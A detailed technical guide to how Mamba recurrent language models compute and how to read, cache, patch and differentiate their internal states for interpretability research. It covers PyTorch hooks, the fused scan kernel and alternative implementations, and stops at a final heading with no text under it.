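# Instrumenting Mamba and other recurrent language models for interpretability

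## How a Mamba layer computes and what a hook can reach

Mamba is a neural network architecture for language modelling and other sequence tasks. Gu and Dao (2023) proposed it in *Mamba* as an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most large language models. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Interpretability researchers try to explain these predictions from the model's intermediate values, so they need code that can read and change those values while the model runs. This code was slow to arrive for Mamba because the fast GPU routine published with the model computes the model's memory internally and returns only the final result.

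That memory makes Mamba a recurrent model. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and reads the whole record at each step, through an operation called attention. A recurrent model keeps a fixed-size memory, called the state and written h, and updates it once per token. Gu and Dao describe the difference as one of compression. Attention does not compress the text at all, which makes it effective but also makes its record grow with every token. A recurrent model spends the same time on each new token however long the text is, but it can use only the information kept in its state.

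For example, state-spaces' *mamba-370m*, which Gu and Dao released on 3 December 2023, has 48 layers, with vectors of 1024 numbers passing between them (d_model). Each layer has 2048 channels (d_inner), with 16 state entries per channel (d_state). These sizes are listed in Phylliida's *Mamba Lens*, a version of Mamba written for interpretability work.

### One layer, in order

The residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer for each token. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds the update back. For L tokens, the layer's input is an L × 1024 array, with an extra leading dimension when several sequences are batched. The layer first rescales each token's vector in a normalization step.

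The input projection, a single matrix, then expands each token's 1024 numbers to 4096, and the code splits the result into two halves of 2048. One half goes on towards the recurrence, and the other, z, is used as a gate at the end.

The layer then applies a causal convolution to the first half. In each channel separately, the convolution replaces the value at position t with a weighted sum of the values at positions t−3 through t, so no later token enters the sum. The layer passes the result through SiLU, the smooth function z · sigmoid(z). The output, x_t, is the input to the recurrence and has 2048 numbers per token.

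The layer uses x_t to compute the recurrence coefficients B_t, C_t and Δ_t for that token. A matrix maps the 2048 numbers in x_t to 96, which the code splits into groups of 64, 16 and 16. The two groups of 16 are B_t and C_t. To get Δ_t, which holds one step size per channel, the layer expands the 64 numbers back to 2048 with a second matrix, adds a bias, and applies softplus, log(1 + e^x), to make the results positive. Using two matrices with 64 numbers in between takes a sixteenth of the weights that a direct 2048 × 2048 matrix would. The remaining coefficient, A, consists of 2048 × 16 learned numbers, all negative, and is the same for every token.

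Δ, A and B belong to a description of the state in continuous time. Discretization turns them into the per-token coefficients Ā and B̄, and the selective scan, Mamba's name for its recurrence, runs on those:

```
Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A)                 2048 × 16
B̄_t = Δ_t B_t                    2048 × 16
h_t = Ā_t h_(t−1) + B̄_t x_t      2048 × 16
y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t            2048
```

The products in the first three lines are elementwise. Each pair of channel i and state entry n has its own decay, exp(Δ_t[i] · A[i,n]), and channels don't mix. In the last line, C_t h_t is a weighted sum over the 16 entries of each channel, and D is one learned number per channel that carries x_t to the output without going through the state. The state starts at zero and holds 32,768 numbers per layer and sequence, or about 1.57 million over the 48 layers, however many tokens the model has read.

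Finally, the layer multiplies y_t elementwise by SiLU(z_t), and the output projection maps the 2048 results back to 1024 dimensions for the residual stream. The input and output projections hold about 6.3 million of the layer's 6.7 million parameters. The parameters that control the model's memory are among the remaining 0.4 million.

### One update with small numbers

This example uses one channel and two of its state entries, with A = (−1, −2), B_t = (1, −0.5), C_t = (0.5, 1) and D = 0.2. The old state is (2, 1), the input x_t is 3, and the step size Δ_t is 0.1.

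Then Ā_t = (exp(−0.1), exp(−0.2)) = (0.905, 0.819) and B̄_t = (0.1, −0.05), so the layer keeps most of the old state. The new state is (0.905 · 2 + 0.1 · 3, 0.819 · 1 − 0.05 · 3) = (2.11, 0.67). The output is 0.5 · 2.11 + 1 · 0.67 + 0.2 · 3 = 2.32.

With Δ_t = 2 and everything else unchanged, Ā_t falls to (0.135, 0.018), B̄_t becomes (2, −1), and the new state is (6.27, −2.98). The old state contributes 0.27 to the first entry and 0.02 to the second, and the rest comes from the new input. As Δ increases from near zero, the layer goes from keeping its memory and nearly ignoring the token to overwriting the memory with it. The layer is called "selective" because it computes Δ from the text, so which tokens stay in memory depends on the text.

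A rewrite of this code that follows the formula for B̄ in Gu and Dao's paper computes different states from the released model. The paper gives (ΔA)⁻¹(exp(ΔA) − 1) · ΔB, but the released code uses the shorter ΔB. In Skeptric's *Mamba Lanugage Model Inference* (2024), a notebook that works through the official code with the smaller mamba-130m, a plain PyTorch loop with ΔB came within 0.0008 of the official GPU routine's output on a five-token prompt. Skeptric derives the short form as a first-order approximation and expects the error to be small, which holds only while Δ times A is small. Gu and Dao initialize the 16 entries of A at −1 to −16 and Δ between 0.001 and 0.1. At Δ = 0.1, the two formulas differ by about 5 percent for the first entry, but for the last one the long formula gives half of what the short one gives.

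The choice of formula also affects how to read Δ. Gu and Dao use the long formula to prove that with one state entry per channel, A = −1 and B = 1, the recurrence becomes the gate of older recurrent networks, h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t, with g_t between 0 and 1. Under the short formula, the weight on the new input has no upper limit, and the two weights no longer add up to one.

### Why the state matters

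The projections, the SiLU functions and the gate process each token separately. Gu and Dao write that such gating "does not interact along the sequence axis". Only the convolution and the recurrence move information between tokens. The convolution reaches three positions back, so within one layer, information from tokens before that can arrive only through the recurrent state h. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the same division in the successor model Mamba-2, where the convolution acts as a local memory and is followed by a linear state update.

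Stacking layers extends the convolution's reach. Over 48 layers, it could in principle relay information from 144 positions back without any state carried between tokens, though we can infer little from this upper limit about what a trained model does.

Two of Gu and Dao's experiments show how much Mamba depends on its recurrence. In Selective Copying, a synthetic task, a model must reproduce tokens scattered at random among filler. With the gate kept in both versions, the Mamba block reached 99.8 percent accuracy with the selective scan and 56.4 percent when Gu and Dao replaced the scan with S4, an older recurrence whose coefficients are the same at every token. In the other experiment, they trained a two-layer model on sequences of 256 tokens to complete a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the sequence, and it still did so perfectly at more than a million tokens. Two layers of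 four-token convolution reach back only six positions, so the state must have carried the pair.

Writing the recurrence out in full shows what h contains:

```
h_t = sum over j ≤ t of  exp(A · (Δ_(j+1) + … + Δ_t)) · B̄_j x_j
```

Each earlier token adds a contribution to h, and that contribution shrinks according to the total Δ since the token. With A = −1 and Δ = 0.1 at every token, 13.5 percent of a contribution remains after 20 tokens; with Δ = 0.001, 98 percent remains. Because h holds only the sum of these contributions, a researcher who wants to separate them also needs Δ and B̄ for every position.

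### Modules, hooks and the rule

Most of this code uses PyTorch, a Python library that organizes a network as modules. A module is an object that holds learned parameters and a function, forward(), that turns inputs into outputs. A module can contain other modules, and its parameters include those of every module inside it, according to PyTorch's notes on modules. A Mamba layer is a module that contains smaller ones, such as the input projection.

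A forward hook is a function that the user attaches to a module. PyTorch calls the hook each time forward() has computed an output, according to *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, which documents the variant that covers all modules at once. The hook receives the module, its input and its output, and if it returns a value, that value replaces the output. Both forward() and the hooks run in the code that executes when a program calls the module. In the older PyTorch source that the forum thread *Modify output forward hooks* reproduces, this code runs the pre-forward hooks, then forward(), then the forward hooks.

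Because of that design, a hook fires only when code calls its module, and it receives only that module's inputs and outputs. All instrumentation of Mamba depends on this rule. If a program takes the weight matrix out of a module and multiplies by it elsewhere, the result is correct but the module's hook doesn't fire. A hook also can't receive a value computed between two modules, or partway through a module's forward(), unless that value is another module's input or output.

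Skeptric prints the modules inside a Mamba layer: in_proj, conv1d, act, x_proj, dt_proj and out_proj. Below is what hooks on these modules would receive for mamba-370m and an input of L tokens if the code called every module.

| Value | Shape | What a hook receives |
|---|---|---|
| First half and gate z | L × 2048 each | Output of in_proj, both halves joined |
| Convolution result | L × 2048 | Output of conv1d, with three surplus positions that the layer discards |
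| x, after SiLU | L × 2048 | Input of x_proj |
| B and C | L × 16 each | Output of x_proj, joined to the 64 numbers for Δ |
| Δ | L × 2048 | Output of dt_proj, before softplus |
| Ā and B̄ | L × 2048 × 16 each | Nothing |
| h | 2048 × 16 after each token | Nothing |
| y, before the gate | L × 2048 | Nothing |
| y, after the gate | L × 2048 | Input of out_proj |
| The layer's update | L × 1024 | Output of out_proj |

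The lower half of the table has a gap at the recurrence. No module computes the recurrence, so hooks can't reach it, even in code that calls every module. Mamba's fast GPU path also skips most of the module calls.

A hook can also receive misleading values. vLLM, an engine for serving language models, applies dt_proj without its bias in its Mamba layer, the *mamba mixer*, because the scan kernel (the GPU routine that runs the recurrence) adds the bias later. A hook on dt_proj there receives 2048 plausible numbers per token, but without the bias, applying softplus to them does not give Δ.

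### Caching, patching and ablation

Researchers developed the main methods for studying internal values on transformers, where the value they most expect to be able to read is the attention pattern. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) defines this pattern as the weights that an attention head, one of several parallel attention units in a layer, computes for the token at position i over each position j up to i. The weights add up to one, and the head's output is a sum over those positions in these proportions. The primer notes that researchers have generally judged raw attention weights an unfaithful explanation of what a model does, although the pattern appears to show which tokens the model uses. The head computes the pattern partway through the attention module, so a hook that sees only the module's inputs and outputs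 can't reach it. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, solves this by passing such values through extra modules that return them unchanged and exist only so that hooks can attach.

Caching means storing internal values during one forward pass for later study. The stored set is the activation cache. It needs read access only.

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another run and measures how the output changes. In Ferrando and colleagues' example, the model would normally continue "Rome is in" with "Italy". Replacing one feed-forward block's output at one position with its output for "Paris is in" changes the prediction to "France". The block's output at that position evidently carries information that the answer depends on. The effect is usually measured as the change in the difference between the two answers' scores.

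Ablation removes the information in a value by overwriting it with something uninformative, such as zeros, noise or an average over many inputs. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and noise can put a model in conditions that never occur in ordinary use, so the resulting damage is weak evidence of the component's normal role. In a Mamba layer, setting h to zero after token t erases everything that layer's state held from that token and all earlier ones. The next three positions still receive some of that information through the convolution.

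Patching h is harder to implement than caching it. The recurrence computes each state from the previous one, so the replacement has to happen after the update for token t and before the update for token t+1. Editing a stored copy of h_t after the scan has finished does not change any later state.

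## December 2023: the fused scan kernel and what it hides

Recurrent networks had posed the same problem before Mamba. The LSTM, the most common recurrent network before transformers, keeps two vectors per layer: a cell state, which carries its long-term memory, and a hidden state, which it computes from the cell state and passes on. On an NVIDIA GPU, PyTorch's LSTM module processes the whole sequence in a single call to cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network routines. This call returns the top layer's hidden state at every token, but it returns the other layers' hidden states and all the cell states only after the last token. Researchers who wanted the earlier cell states had to run the network one token at a time with PyTorch's LSTMCell module, which is much slower. Gu and Dao also gave up access to intermediate states for speed in Mamba, whose state has 16 numbers per channel instead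 of one.

### Why the states stay on the chip

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. Gu and Dao argue that the speed of most GPU operations other than matrix multiplication, including the selective scan, depends on how fast the GPU can move numbers between the two.

The straightforward way to run the scan causes a lot of this traffic. The program computes Ā and B̄x for all tokens and writes them to main memory. It then reads them back to run the recurrence, writes out h, and reads h back to multiply it by C. In mamba-370m, each of these three tensors has L × 2048 × 16 entries, which is 32.8 million numbers per layer for a text of 1000 tokens. Writing and reading all three once moves about 197 million numbers per layer to produce an output, y, of about 2 million.

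Gu and Dao put all these steps into one GPU routine, the fused kernel. It reads x, Δ, A, B and C into on-chip memory, computes Ā, B̄ and h there, multiplies h by C, and writes back only results about the size of y. On the same text, it moves about 10 million numbers, including those for the gate. Gu and Dao report that fusing the steps makes the operation 20 to 40 times faster in practice. Training would normally require storing h for the backward pass, which computes gradients, but they recompute h during that pass instead.

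The kernel also processes many tokens in parallel, but this seems to matter less for speed. *mamba triton* rewrites the scan in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels in Python. According to its README, a version that loops through the tokens in order is only about 2.5 times slower than the official kernel. The README doesn't list the GPU or the text length, so the figure is rough. If it holds, most of the speed comes from keeping the large tensors out of main memory, and any kernel that writes out every state loses much of that advantage.

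### What goes in

The kernel is a compiled function called selective_scan_cuda.fwd. lrnnx, a library of recurrent layers, includes a modified copy of Mamba's Python interface to it, with a description of every argument. The original call takes nine arguments:

```
out, x, out_z = selective_scan_cuda.fwd(
    u, delta, A, B, C, D, z, delta_bias, delta_softplus)
```

The names are confusing. In this code, u is the input to the recurrence, which the formulas in the previous section call x_t, and x is a tensor of saved states. For one sequence of L tokens in mamba-370m, the arguments are:

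| Argument | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| u | 1 × 2048 × L | x_t, after the convolution and SiLU |
| delta | 1 × 2048 × L | Δ before the bias and softplus |
| A | 2048 × 16 | The learned decay rates |
| B, C | 1 × 1 × 16 × L each | B_t and C_t for every token |
| D | 2048 | The learned weights that carry x_t past the state |
| z | 1 × 2048 × L | The gate before SiLU (optional) |
| delta_bias | 2048 | The bias of dt_proj |
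| delta_softplus | True or False | Whether the kernel applies softplus |

The token index comes last in these shapes, because the kernel reads along the sequence. PyTorch's linear layers put the channels last, so anyone who intercepts the arguments has to transpose them before comparing them with values from hooks.

The fused scan kernel adds the bias to delta, applies softplus, and computes Ā and B̄ internally, so Ā and B̄ are not among its arguments. The bias is initialized between about −6.9 and −2.3. Where delta is near zero before the bias is added, applying softplus without the bias gives 0.69 instead of a Δ between 0.001 and 0.1.

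The kernel doesn't return Ā and B̄, but once the bias is added, a researcher can rebuild them exactly with two lines of PyTorch. Getting h takes more work because it requires running the recurrence again.

### How the kernel runs a recurrence in parallel

Each state depends on the previous one, which seems to force the GPU to process tokens in order. The kernel avoids this by describing each token's update as a pair of numbers, a = Ā_t and b = B̄_t x_t, for one channel and one state entry. Applying the pair to a state h gives a·h + b. Two updates in a row are again an update of the same form, so the kernel can merge their pairs before it knows the state they apply to:

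```
(a0, b0) then (a1, b1)  =  (a1·a0,  a1·b0 + b1)
```

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) includes a copy of the Mamba 1.1.1 source, where this rule is a single line in an operator called SSMScanOp. The rule is associative, so the grouping of the merges doesn't change the result.

Suppose four tokens each have a = 0.5, their b values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the state starts at zero. Computed sequentially, the states are 1, 2.5, 4.25 and 6.125. A parallel scan can merge tokens 1 and 2 into (0.25, 2.5) and, at the same time, tokens 3 and 4 into (0.25, 5.5). Merging these two pairs gives (0.0625, 6.125), whose second number is the correct final state. The scan arranges such merges to produce the state after every token. In principle, 11 rounds of merging can replace 2048 sequential steps.

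In this example, 5.5 is the state the model would have had if the text had started at token 3, not its actual state at any token. The kernel's working memory is full of such partial results, so a tool that could read it halfway through a scan would still not find h_t for most tokens.

Each channel of each sequence gets its own group of GPU threads, which processes the 16 state entries one at a time. For each entry, the group scans a stretch of tokens, multiplies the resulting states by that entry of C, and adds the products to a running sum for y. It then reuses the same on-chip memory for the next entry, so the 16 entries of h_t never exist at the same time, even on the chip. After the last entry, the kernel has y, including the D x_t term, and if the caller passed z, it multiplies y by SiLU(z).

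### What comes out

The C++ code passes the kernel a list of memory addresses, and the copy of the code that Ali and colleagues published includes this list. Three of the addresses are for outputs. The kernel writes y before the gate to *out*, y after the gate to *out_z*, and a small tensor of saved states to *x*.

The kernel needs this last tensor because on-chip memory can't hold a long text. It cuts the text into chunks and, after each one, saves the merged pair for every channel and state entry so that it can continue from there. The backward pass starts from the same pairs when it recomputes the states inside each chunk. Chunks are 2048 tokens long in the released code. Readers can confirm this length on an installed copy by passing in longer and longer texts, since the third dimension of x is the number of chunks.

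For mamba-370m, x has the shape 1 × 2048 × (number of chunks) × 32. The last dimension holds 16 pairs, with the products of all Ā so far at even positions (counting from zero) and the states at odd positions. With 5000 tokens there are three chunks, and x contains the states after tokens 2048, 4096 and 5000. The kernel therefore keeps 98,304 of the 164 million state values it computes per layer. With 1000 tokens, x contains only the final state.

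The even positions hold the product of all Ā for a state entry, which equals exp(A · total Δ), so its logarithm divided by A gives the sum of that channel's step sizes since the start of the text. This works only while the product is large enough to represent as a 32-bit number. With A = −1 and Δ = 0.001 at every token, the product is still 0.13 after 2048 tokens. With Δ = 0.1, it is around 10⁻⁸⁹, which rounds to zero.

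The Python wrapper around the kernel, `selective_scan_fn`, returns less than the kernel writes. By default it returns a single tensor, which is y after the gate if the caller passed z. With `return_last_state=True`, it also returns the states from the last chunk, which it takes from x as `x[:, :, -1, 1::2]`, but it drops the states at earlier chunk boundaries. It keeps `out` for the backward pass but doesn't return it. Researchers can easily get the states at all chunk boundaries by calling the kernel directly. They can also easily get y before the gate by calling `selective_scan_fn` without z, then multiply it by SiLU(z) in PyTorch.

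The returned state is reliable. A test in Ali and colleagues' copy compares it with the state from a slow plain-PyTorch version of the scan, at lengths from 128 to 4096 tokens, and requires agreement to within 0.002 plus 0.06 percent of the value. The longest input spans two chunks, so the test also covers the hand-over between them. If a model's B is the same at every token, the kernel leaves B out of the scan and applies it later together with C, so lrnnx multiplies the last state by B to correct it. Mamba's B changes with every token, so its states don't need this correction.

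A researcher who wants h at every token could change the kernel to write it out, but would have to edit the CUDA and C++ source and recompile the package. The Mamba package downloads a precompiled version if one exists, so many users never install the tools to compile it.

The unmodified kernel can also return every state, because C enters only after the recurrence and the caller supplies it. If the caller sets C to 1 for one state entry and 0 for the other 15, and leaves out D and z, the kernel's output for each channel is that entry of h_t at every token. Sixteen such calls per layer, or one call with 16 copies of the sequence in the batch, give the complete h. This takes 16 scans where the model needs one, and it can't change h at token t and have the change affect later tokens, because the model's own scan runs before or after these calls.

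The kernel has no argument for an initial state and always starts from zero, so a user can't scan the first half of a text, edit the state and scan the second half from there. The sequential version in *mamba triton* does accept an initial state.

### mamba_inner_fn and the hooks that never fire

selective_scan_fn leaves the convolution and the projections to other code. The released Mamba layer goes further by default when it processes a whole text, and calls a function named mamba_inner_fn. This function takes the output of the input projection and the raw weights of conv1d, x_proj, dt_proj and out_proj. In lrnnx's copy, it works as follows:

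1. It splits its input into the half for the recurrence and the gate z.
2. A compiled routine applies the convolution and SiLU to the first half, using conv1d's weights.
3. The function multiplies the result by x_proj's weights, which gives B, C and the 64 numbers for Δ.
4. It multiplies those 64 numbers by dt_proj's weights, without the bias.
5. It calls selective_scan_cuda.fwd with all of this.
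6. It multiplies the gated result by out_proj's weights and returns the layer's update, L × 1024.

None of these steps calls a module, and the layer also multiplies by in_proj's weights directly before it calls mamba_inner_fn. Hooks on all five modules therefore don't fire during an ordinary forward pass. PyTorch raises no error, so a researcher who hooks x_proj to record B and C gets an empty cache. Only a hook on the whole Mamba layer still works, and it receives the layer's normalized input and its update.

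Most of the internal values exist as ordinary tensors while mamba_inner_fn runs, but they are local variables that the caller never gets. By default, the function also discards delta and the convolution's output after the forward pass and recomputes them to calculate gradients.

Changing the weights still works, because the function reads them on every call. For example, setting a column of out_proj's weight matrix to zero stops the corresponding channel from contributing to the layer's output. But this removes the channel for every token of every text, so it can't replace an intervention at a single position. Replacing a module with one that has the same weights but does something extra, such as a logging wrapper, has no effect.

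Setting use_fast_path=False on the layer turns this function off. The layer then calls x_proj and out_proj as modules and runs selective_scan_fn between them. Hooks on x_proj receive x, B and C, and hooks on out_proj receive y after the gate. Hooks on in_proj and dt_proj still don't fire, because the code uses their weights directly. The same is true of conv1d if the compiled convolution package is present. Changing this setting is an easy first step for anyone studying a released Mamba model, but it gives no access to h at individual tokens.

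To save time, Mamba's code uses a separate fused kernel to add a layer's update to the residual stream and normalize the result before the next layer. In Ali and colleagues' copy, each block therefore returns a pair, its update and the residual stream before that update, which the next block adds together. A researcher who hooks a block and takes only the second item gets a residual stream that is one layer behind. The final normalization also bypasses its module in the default configuration, so a hook on norm_f doesn't fire.

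### One token at a time

Mamba uses a different code path to generate text. The layer's step function takes one token, the stored state and the last few inputs to the convolution. It calls in_proj, x_proj and out_proj as modules, so hooks on these do fire.

`step` computes the recurrence with a small Triton kernel called `selective_state_update`. The kernel loads the state h, a batch × 2048 × 16 tensor, and computes Δ, Ā and B̄ from its arguments. It then overwrites h with the updated state and computes the output with C, D and the gate. Because the caller holds h as an ordinary tensor, a researcher can read all of it after any token and change it before the next one.

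This made it possible to patch h from the first release of the code. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the text up to token t as a normal prefill with an inference cache. The layers then use selective_scan_fn and store their final states in the cache.
2. Change the state of one layer in the cache.
3. Feed in the remaining tokens one at a time.
4. Compare the model's output with that of an unpatched run.

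The cache stores the convolution's inputs separately from the state, so a researcher who replaces the state with one from a different text may need to replace those inputs too.

The selective_state_update kernel overwrites the state in place, so saving the tensor after each token without copying it produces a list in which every entry is the final state. It can also store states at a different precision from the scan kernel. Both compute with 32-bit numbers, but the scan kernel saves its chunk states in 32 bits, while selective_state_update writes the state back in whatever format the cache uses. In Ali and colleagues' copy, the script that measures generation speed loads the model in 16-bit precision, and a cache in that format rounds the state again after every token. The Mamba README warns that such models are sensitive to the precision of their recurrence. States from the two kernels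 can therefore differ slightly even without any intervention, and researchers should measure this difference before they attribute a small effect to a patch.

The main drawback of this route is the number of kernel calls. For a text of 1000 tokens, the scan kernel runs 48 times in mamba-370m, once per layer, while the step function launches a kernel 48,000 times.

Later code makes intermediate states easier to record. The documentation of NVIDIA's *core.ssm.ops.mamba_ssm* describes an update kernel that accepts several tokens in one call and has an optional argument, intermediate_ssm_states, for a buffer that can hold the state at every token. This buffer, with shape batch × tokens × channels × state entries, is the tensor that Gu and Dao designed their kernel to avoid writing.

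### The gradient that the last state doesn't get

Many interpretability methods need gradients as well as values. For example, a researcher may want to find which input tokens most influence one entry of the state, or train a small vector that pushes the state in some direction when added to the input. PyTorch can't automatically differentiate a compiled kernel, so Mamba's interface supplies a handwritten backward function.

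If the caller asked for the last state, this function receives a gradient for the output y and another for the state, but it uses only the one for y. The description of selective_scan_fn in lrnnx mentions this limit, though the code gives no warning when it runs. The returned state looks as if it supports gradients because PyTorch marks it as the output of a differentiable function.

If the loss depends only on the last state, PyTorch fills in zeros for the missing gradient of y, so the backward function returns a gradient of exactly zero for x, Δ and B, and every weight before them also gets zero. For a channel with A = −1, B = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the true derivative of h_t is 0.1 with respect to x_t and 0.09 with respect to the previous input, but the kernel returns zero for both. If the loss depends on both the state and the output, the gradient includes only the part that comes through the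 output, and the error is harder to notice.

The tests in Ali and colleagues' copy don't catch this because they compare the value of the last state with the plain-PyTorch version but start the backward pass only from the output.

The single-token route doesn't help with gradients. selective_state_update creates an empty output tensor that the Triton kernel fills, and PyTorch doesn't record that operation. A gradient from a later token reaches out_proj and stops there. The residual stream still carries a gradient past the layer, so the backward pass runs without an error but produces gradients that omit everything that passed through the state. Gradients also can't flow from generated text back to the prompt through h, since the cached state is the only link between the two.

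Setting C to select one entry of h gets around the first of these problems. The kernel then returns that entry as its regular output, and the backward function handles its gradient correctly, so a loss on those values has the right gradient with respect to x, Δ and B. This still doesn't provide the derivative of the model's answer with respect to h_t, which a researcher would need to estimate the effect of many patches at once. That derivative requires h_t to be a tensor that the rest of the computation uses, and the fused kernel never creates such a tensor.

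The table shows what each route exposes in a standard Mamba layer. "Argument" means a researcher can read or change the value by wrapping the function that receives it.

| Quantity | mamba_inner_fn (default for a whole text) | selective_scan_fn (use_fast_path=False) | Single-token step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | No | Argument, before bias and softplus | Argument, before bias and softplus |
| Ā | No | No, but easy to recompute | No, but easy to recompute |
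| B̄ | No | No, but easy to recompute | No, but easy to recompute |
| C | No | Argument, and hook on x_proj | Argument, and hook on x_proj |
| h_t | No | After the last token only; chunk boundaries by calling the kernel directly | After every token, and open to changes |
| y before the gate | No | Only if the caller leaves out z | Only if the caller leaves out z |
| Gate, SiLU(z) | No; z is half of an argument | No; z is an argument | No; z is an argument, and half of in_proj's output |
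| y after the gate | No | Return value, and hook on out_proj | Return value, and hook on out_proj |
| Gradient of a loss on h | None | Zero, without a warning | None |

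## Readable versions of the scan and their speed

A researcher who needs h_t as an ordinary tensor can run the recurrence in plain PyTorch instead of using the fused kernel. Mamba's own package contains a function that does this, and other programmers soon wrote faster ones. These functions compute the same recurrence but differ in speed and in how a researcher can edit a state so that the edit affects later tokens.

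### The loop in Mamba's own package

The function `selective_scan_ref` sits in the same file as the Python interface to the kernel and takes the same arguments. It converts its inputs to 32-bit floating point, adds the bias to delta and applies softplus. Then it computes Ā and the product B̄x for all tokens at once. For one text of L tokens in mamba-370m, each of these tensors has the shape 1 × 2048 × L × 16. A Python loop then goes through the tokens. Simplified, and with h for the variable that the code calls x, it looks like this:

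```
h = zeros(1, 2048, 16)
for t in range(L):
    h = A_bar[:, :, t] * h + Bx_bar[:, :, t]
    # h is now h_t: read it or replace it here
    y_t = (h * C[:, None, :, t]).sum(-1)
    ys.append(y_t)
```

After the loop, the function stacks the outputs, adds D x_t, multiplies by SiLU(z) and converts the result back to the input's data type.

No module hook can reach the commented line. Replacing h there affects y_t and every later state. Replacing it after the line that computes y_t leaves the output at token t unchanged and affects only later tokens. Anyone who reports a patch on h should therefore say which position they used.

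A researcher can record the states by appending h to a list at the commented line. Each step creates a new tensor, so the list keeps a separate state for every token, whereas the single-token kernel overwrites its state. Edits should also create a new tensor, because the backward pass can fail if code changes h in place after PyTorch has used it to compute y_t.

The loop also provides the hidden-state gradient that the fused kernel drops. PyTorch records every step, so calling `h.retain_grad()` at token t makes the derivative of the model's answer with respect to h_t available after the backward pass. This derivative includes the effect of h_t on all later states.

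Because `selective_scan_ref` returns only the output and, on request, the last state, researchers have to work with an edited copy. They can make the released model run that copy by setting `use_fast_path=False` and assigning the copy to `selective_scan_fn` in `mamba_simple.py`, where the layer looks up the name. In lrnnx's version, the file with the loop imports the compiled kernel at the top. This import fails on a machine without the kernel, so the researcher has to move the function to a separate file.

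lrnnx also extends the loop with a choice of formulas for B̄. The default is the short form, ΔB, and another option is the long formula from Gu and Dao's paper. Running one layer with each formula would show how much its states depend on the approximation.

### Why the loop is slow

On a 1,024-token text, mamba-370m runs 1,024 loop steps in each of its 48 layers. These 49,152 steps must run one after another. Each step launches at least three GPU operations (a multiplication, an addition and the weighted sum for y_t), or about 150,000 in total.

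Each of these operations handles only 32,768 state values. A modern GPU does that much arithmetic faster than Python and PyTorch can prepare and launch the operation, so it is idle most of the time. Assuming each launch takes 10 microseconds, the forward pass would take about 1.5 seconds even if the arithmetic took no time.

The number of launches doesn't depend on the batch size, so running many texts together should take little extra time until the GPU is fully occupied. Using the loop only where it is needed also saves time. A researcher studying one layer's state can leave the other 47 layers on the fused kernel and run 1,024 steps instead of 49,152.

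The function also allocates two large temporary tensors before the first step of the loop, Ā and B̄x, which take 134 MB each per layer for a single text of this length. Computing them inside the loop, one token at a time, would save this memory but add launches.

### mamba-minimal and mamba.py

mamba-minimal is a version of the whole model in one PyTorch file, by the GitHub user johnma2006. It keeps the Python loop and simplifies the code around it. In a comment on the short formula for B̄, its author reports being told by Mamba's authors that A matters more and that the simplification hardly changes performance.

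The file calls in_proj, conv1d, x_proj, dt_proj and out_proj as modules, so hooks on all five fire. A hook on dt_proj receives its output with the bias included, and applying softplus to that output gives Δ. Each block adds its update to the residual stream before returning, so a hook on a block gets the full residual stream instead of the pair that the official blocks return. The states exist one at a time inside the loop, as in `selective_scan_ref`, and reading them requires the same edit. The model keeps no cache between calls, so it reprocesses the whole text for every token it generates.

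mamba.py, by the GitHub user alxndrTL, builds on mamba-minimal and replaces the loop with a parallel scan written in PyTorch, called `pscan`. It uses the same merge rule as the fused kernel but applies it to whole tensors in main memory.

For four tokens with a = 0.5 and b = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the true states are 1, 2.5, 4.25 and 6.125. An upward pass first merges token 1 into token 2 and token 3 into token 4, which gives 1, 2.5, 3 and 5.5. It then merges token 2 into token 4, which turns 5.5 into 6.125. Only token 3 is still wrong, and a downward pass corrects it from 3 to 4.25 by adding half of token 2's state.

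For 1,024 tokens, `pscan` takes about 20 rounds per layer instead of 1,024 steps. Each round launches a few operations on tensors that cover many tokens, so the GPU does more work per launch. But `pscan` needs more memory because it copies both Ā and B̄x before it starts.

In mamba.py, `pscan` returns a tensor of shape 1 × L × 2048 × 16 that contains every h_t, and the next line of code multiplies it by C. The scan function that calls `pscan` returns only y, so it needs a small edit to return the states too.

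Changing this tensor is less useful than reading it. If a researcher replaces the state at token t, y_t changes but later states don't, because the scan has already finished. The replacement has to happen in the inputs to the scan. Setting Ā_t to 0 and B̄_t x_t to the desired state does this, since the recurrence then gives

```
h_t = 0 · h_(t−1) + new state
```

and the later states follow from it. In the four-token example, giving token 2 the values a = 0 and b = 10 produces the states 1, 10, 8 and 8. Each channel and state entry has its own recurrence, so the same method can replace a single entry of h_t and leave the rest alone.

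The gradient that PyTorch computes for the output of `pscan` at token t covers only the path through y_t. To get the full derivative with respect to h_t, a researcher can read the gradient of B̄_t x_t instead. This gradient equals the full derivative because a small change to B̄_t x_t changes h_t by the same amount.

With the option pscan=False, mamba.py runs a Python loop that collects every state. It also has a function for generating one token at a time, which returns the new state to the caller.

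### Scan kernels in Triton

mamba-triton contains copies of both mamba-minimal's loop and mamba.py's `pscan`, and adds two GPU kernels of its own. One goes through the tokens in order and the other scans in parallel. Both run the whole scan of a layer in one launch, which removes the Python overhead.

The sequential kernel stores h after every token in a main-memory buffer large enough to hold every state. The Python function that wraps the kernel returns only the output and the final state to the repository's test script, so researchers who want the buffer need to change that function. They don't need a CUDA compiler, since Triton compiles its kernels when the program runs.

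This kernel takes about 2.5 times as long as the official one, including the time to write out every state. A kernel can therefore store h at each token and still run at fairly close to the speed of the fused kernel, although this kernel keeps Ā and B̄x on the chip.

Because the kernel accepts an initial state, a researcher can patch h_t with two launches:

1. Scan tokens 1 to t and take the final state.
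2. Change it.
3. Scan the remaining tokens with the changed state as the initial state.

Inside the layer, x, Δ, B and C are already computed for the whole text, so the researcher only has to cut them at token t, without restoring the convolution's inputs. It is less clear whether gradients pass through the cut. The repository's gradient test turns off gradients for the initial state, so it doesn't check this.

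The author warns that the parallel kernel behaves differently at different input lengths and says it is slower than the sequential one, so there is little reason to use it for interpretability.

### Which path Hugging Face's code takes

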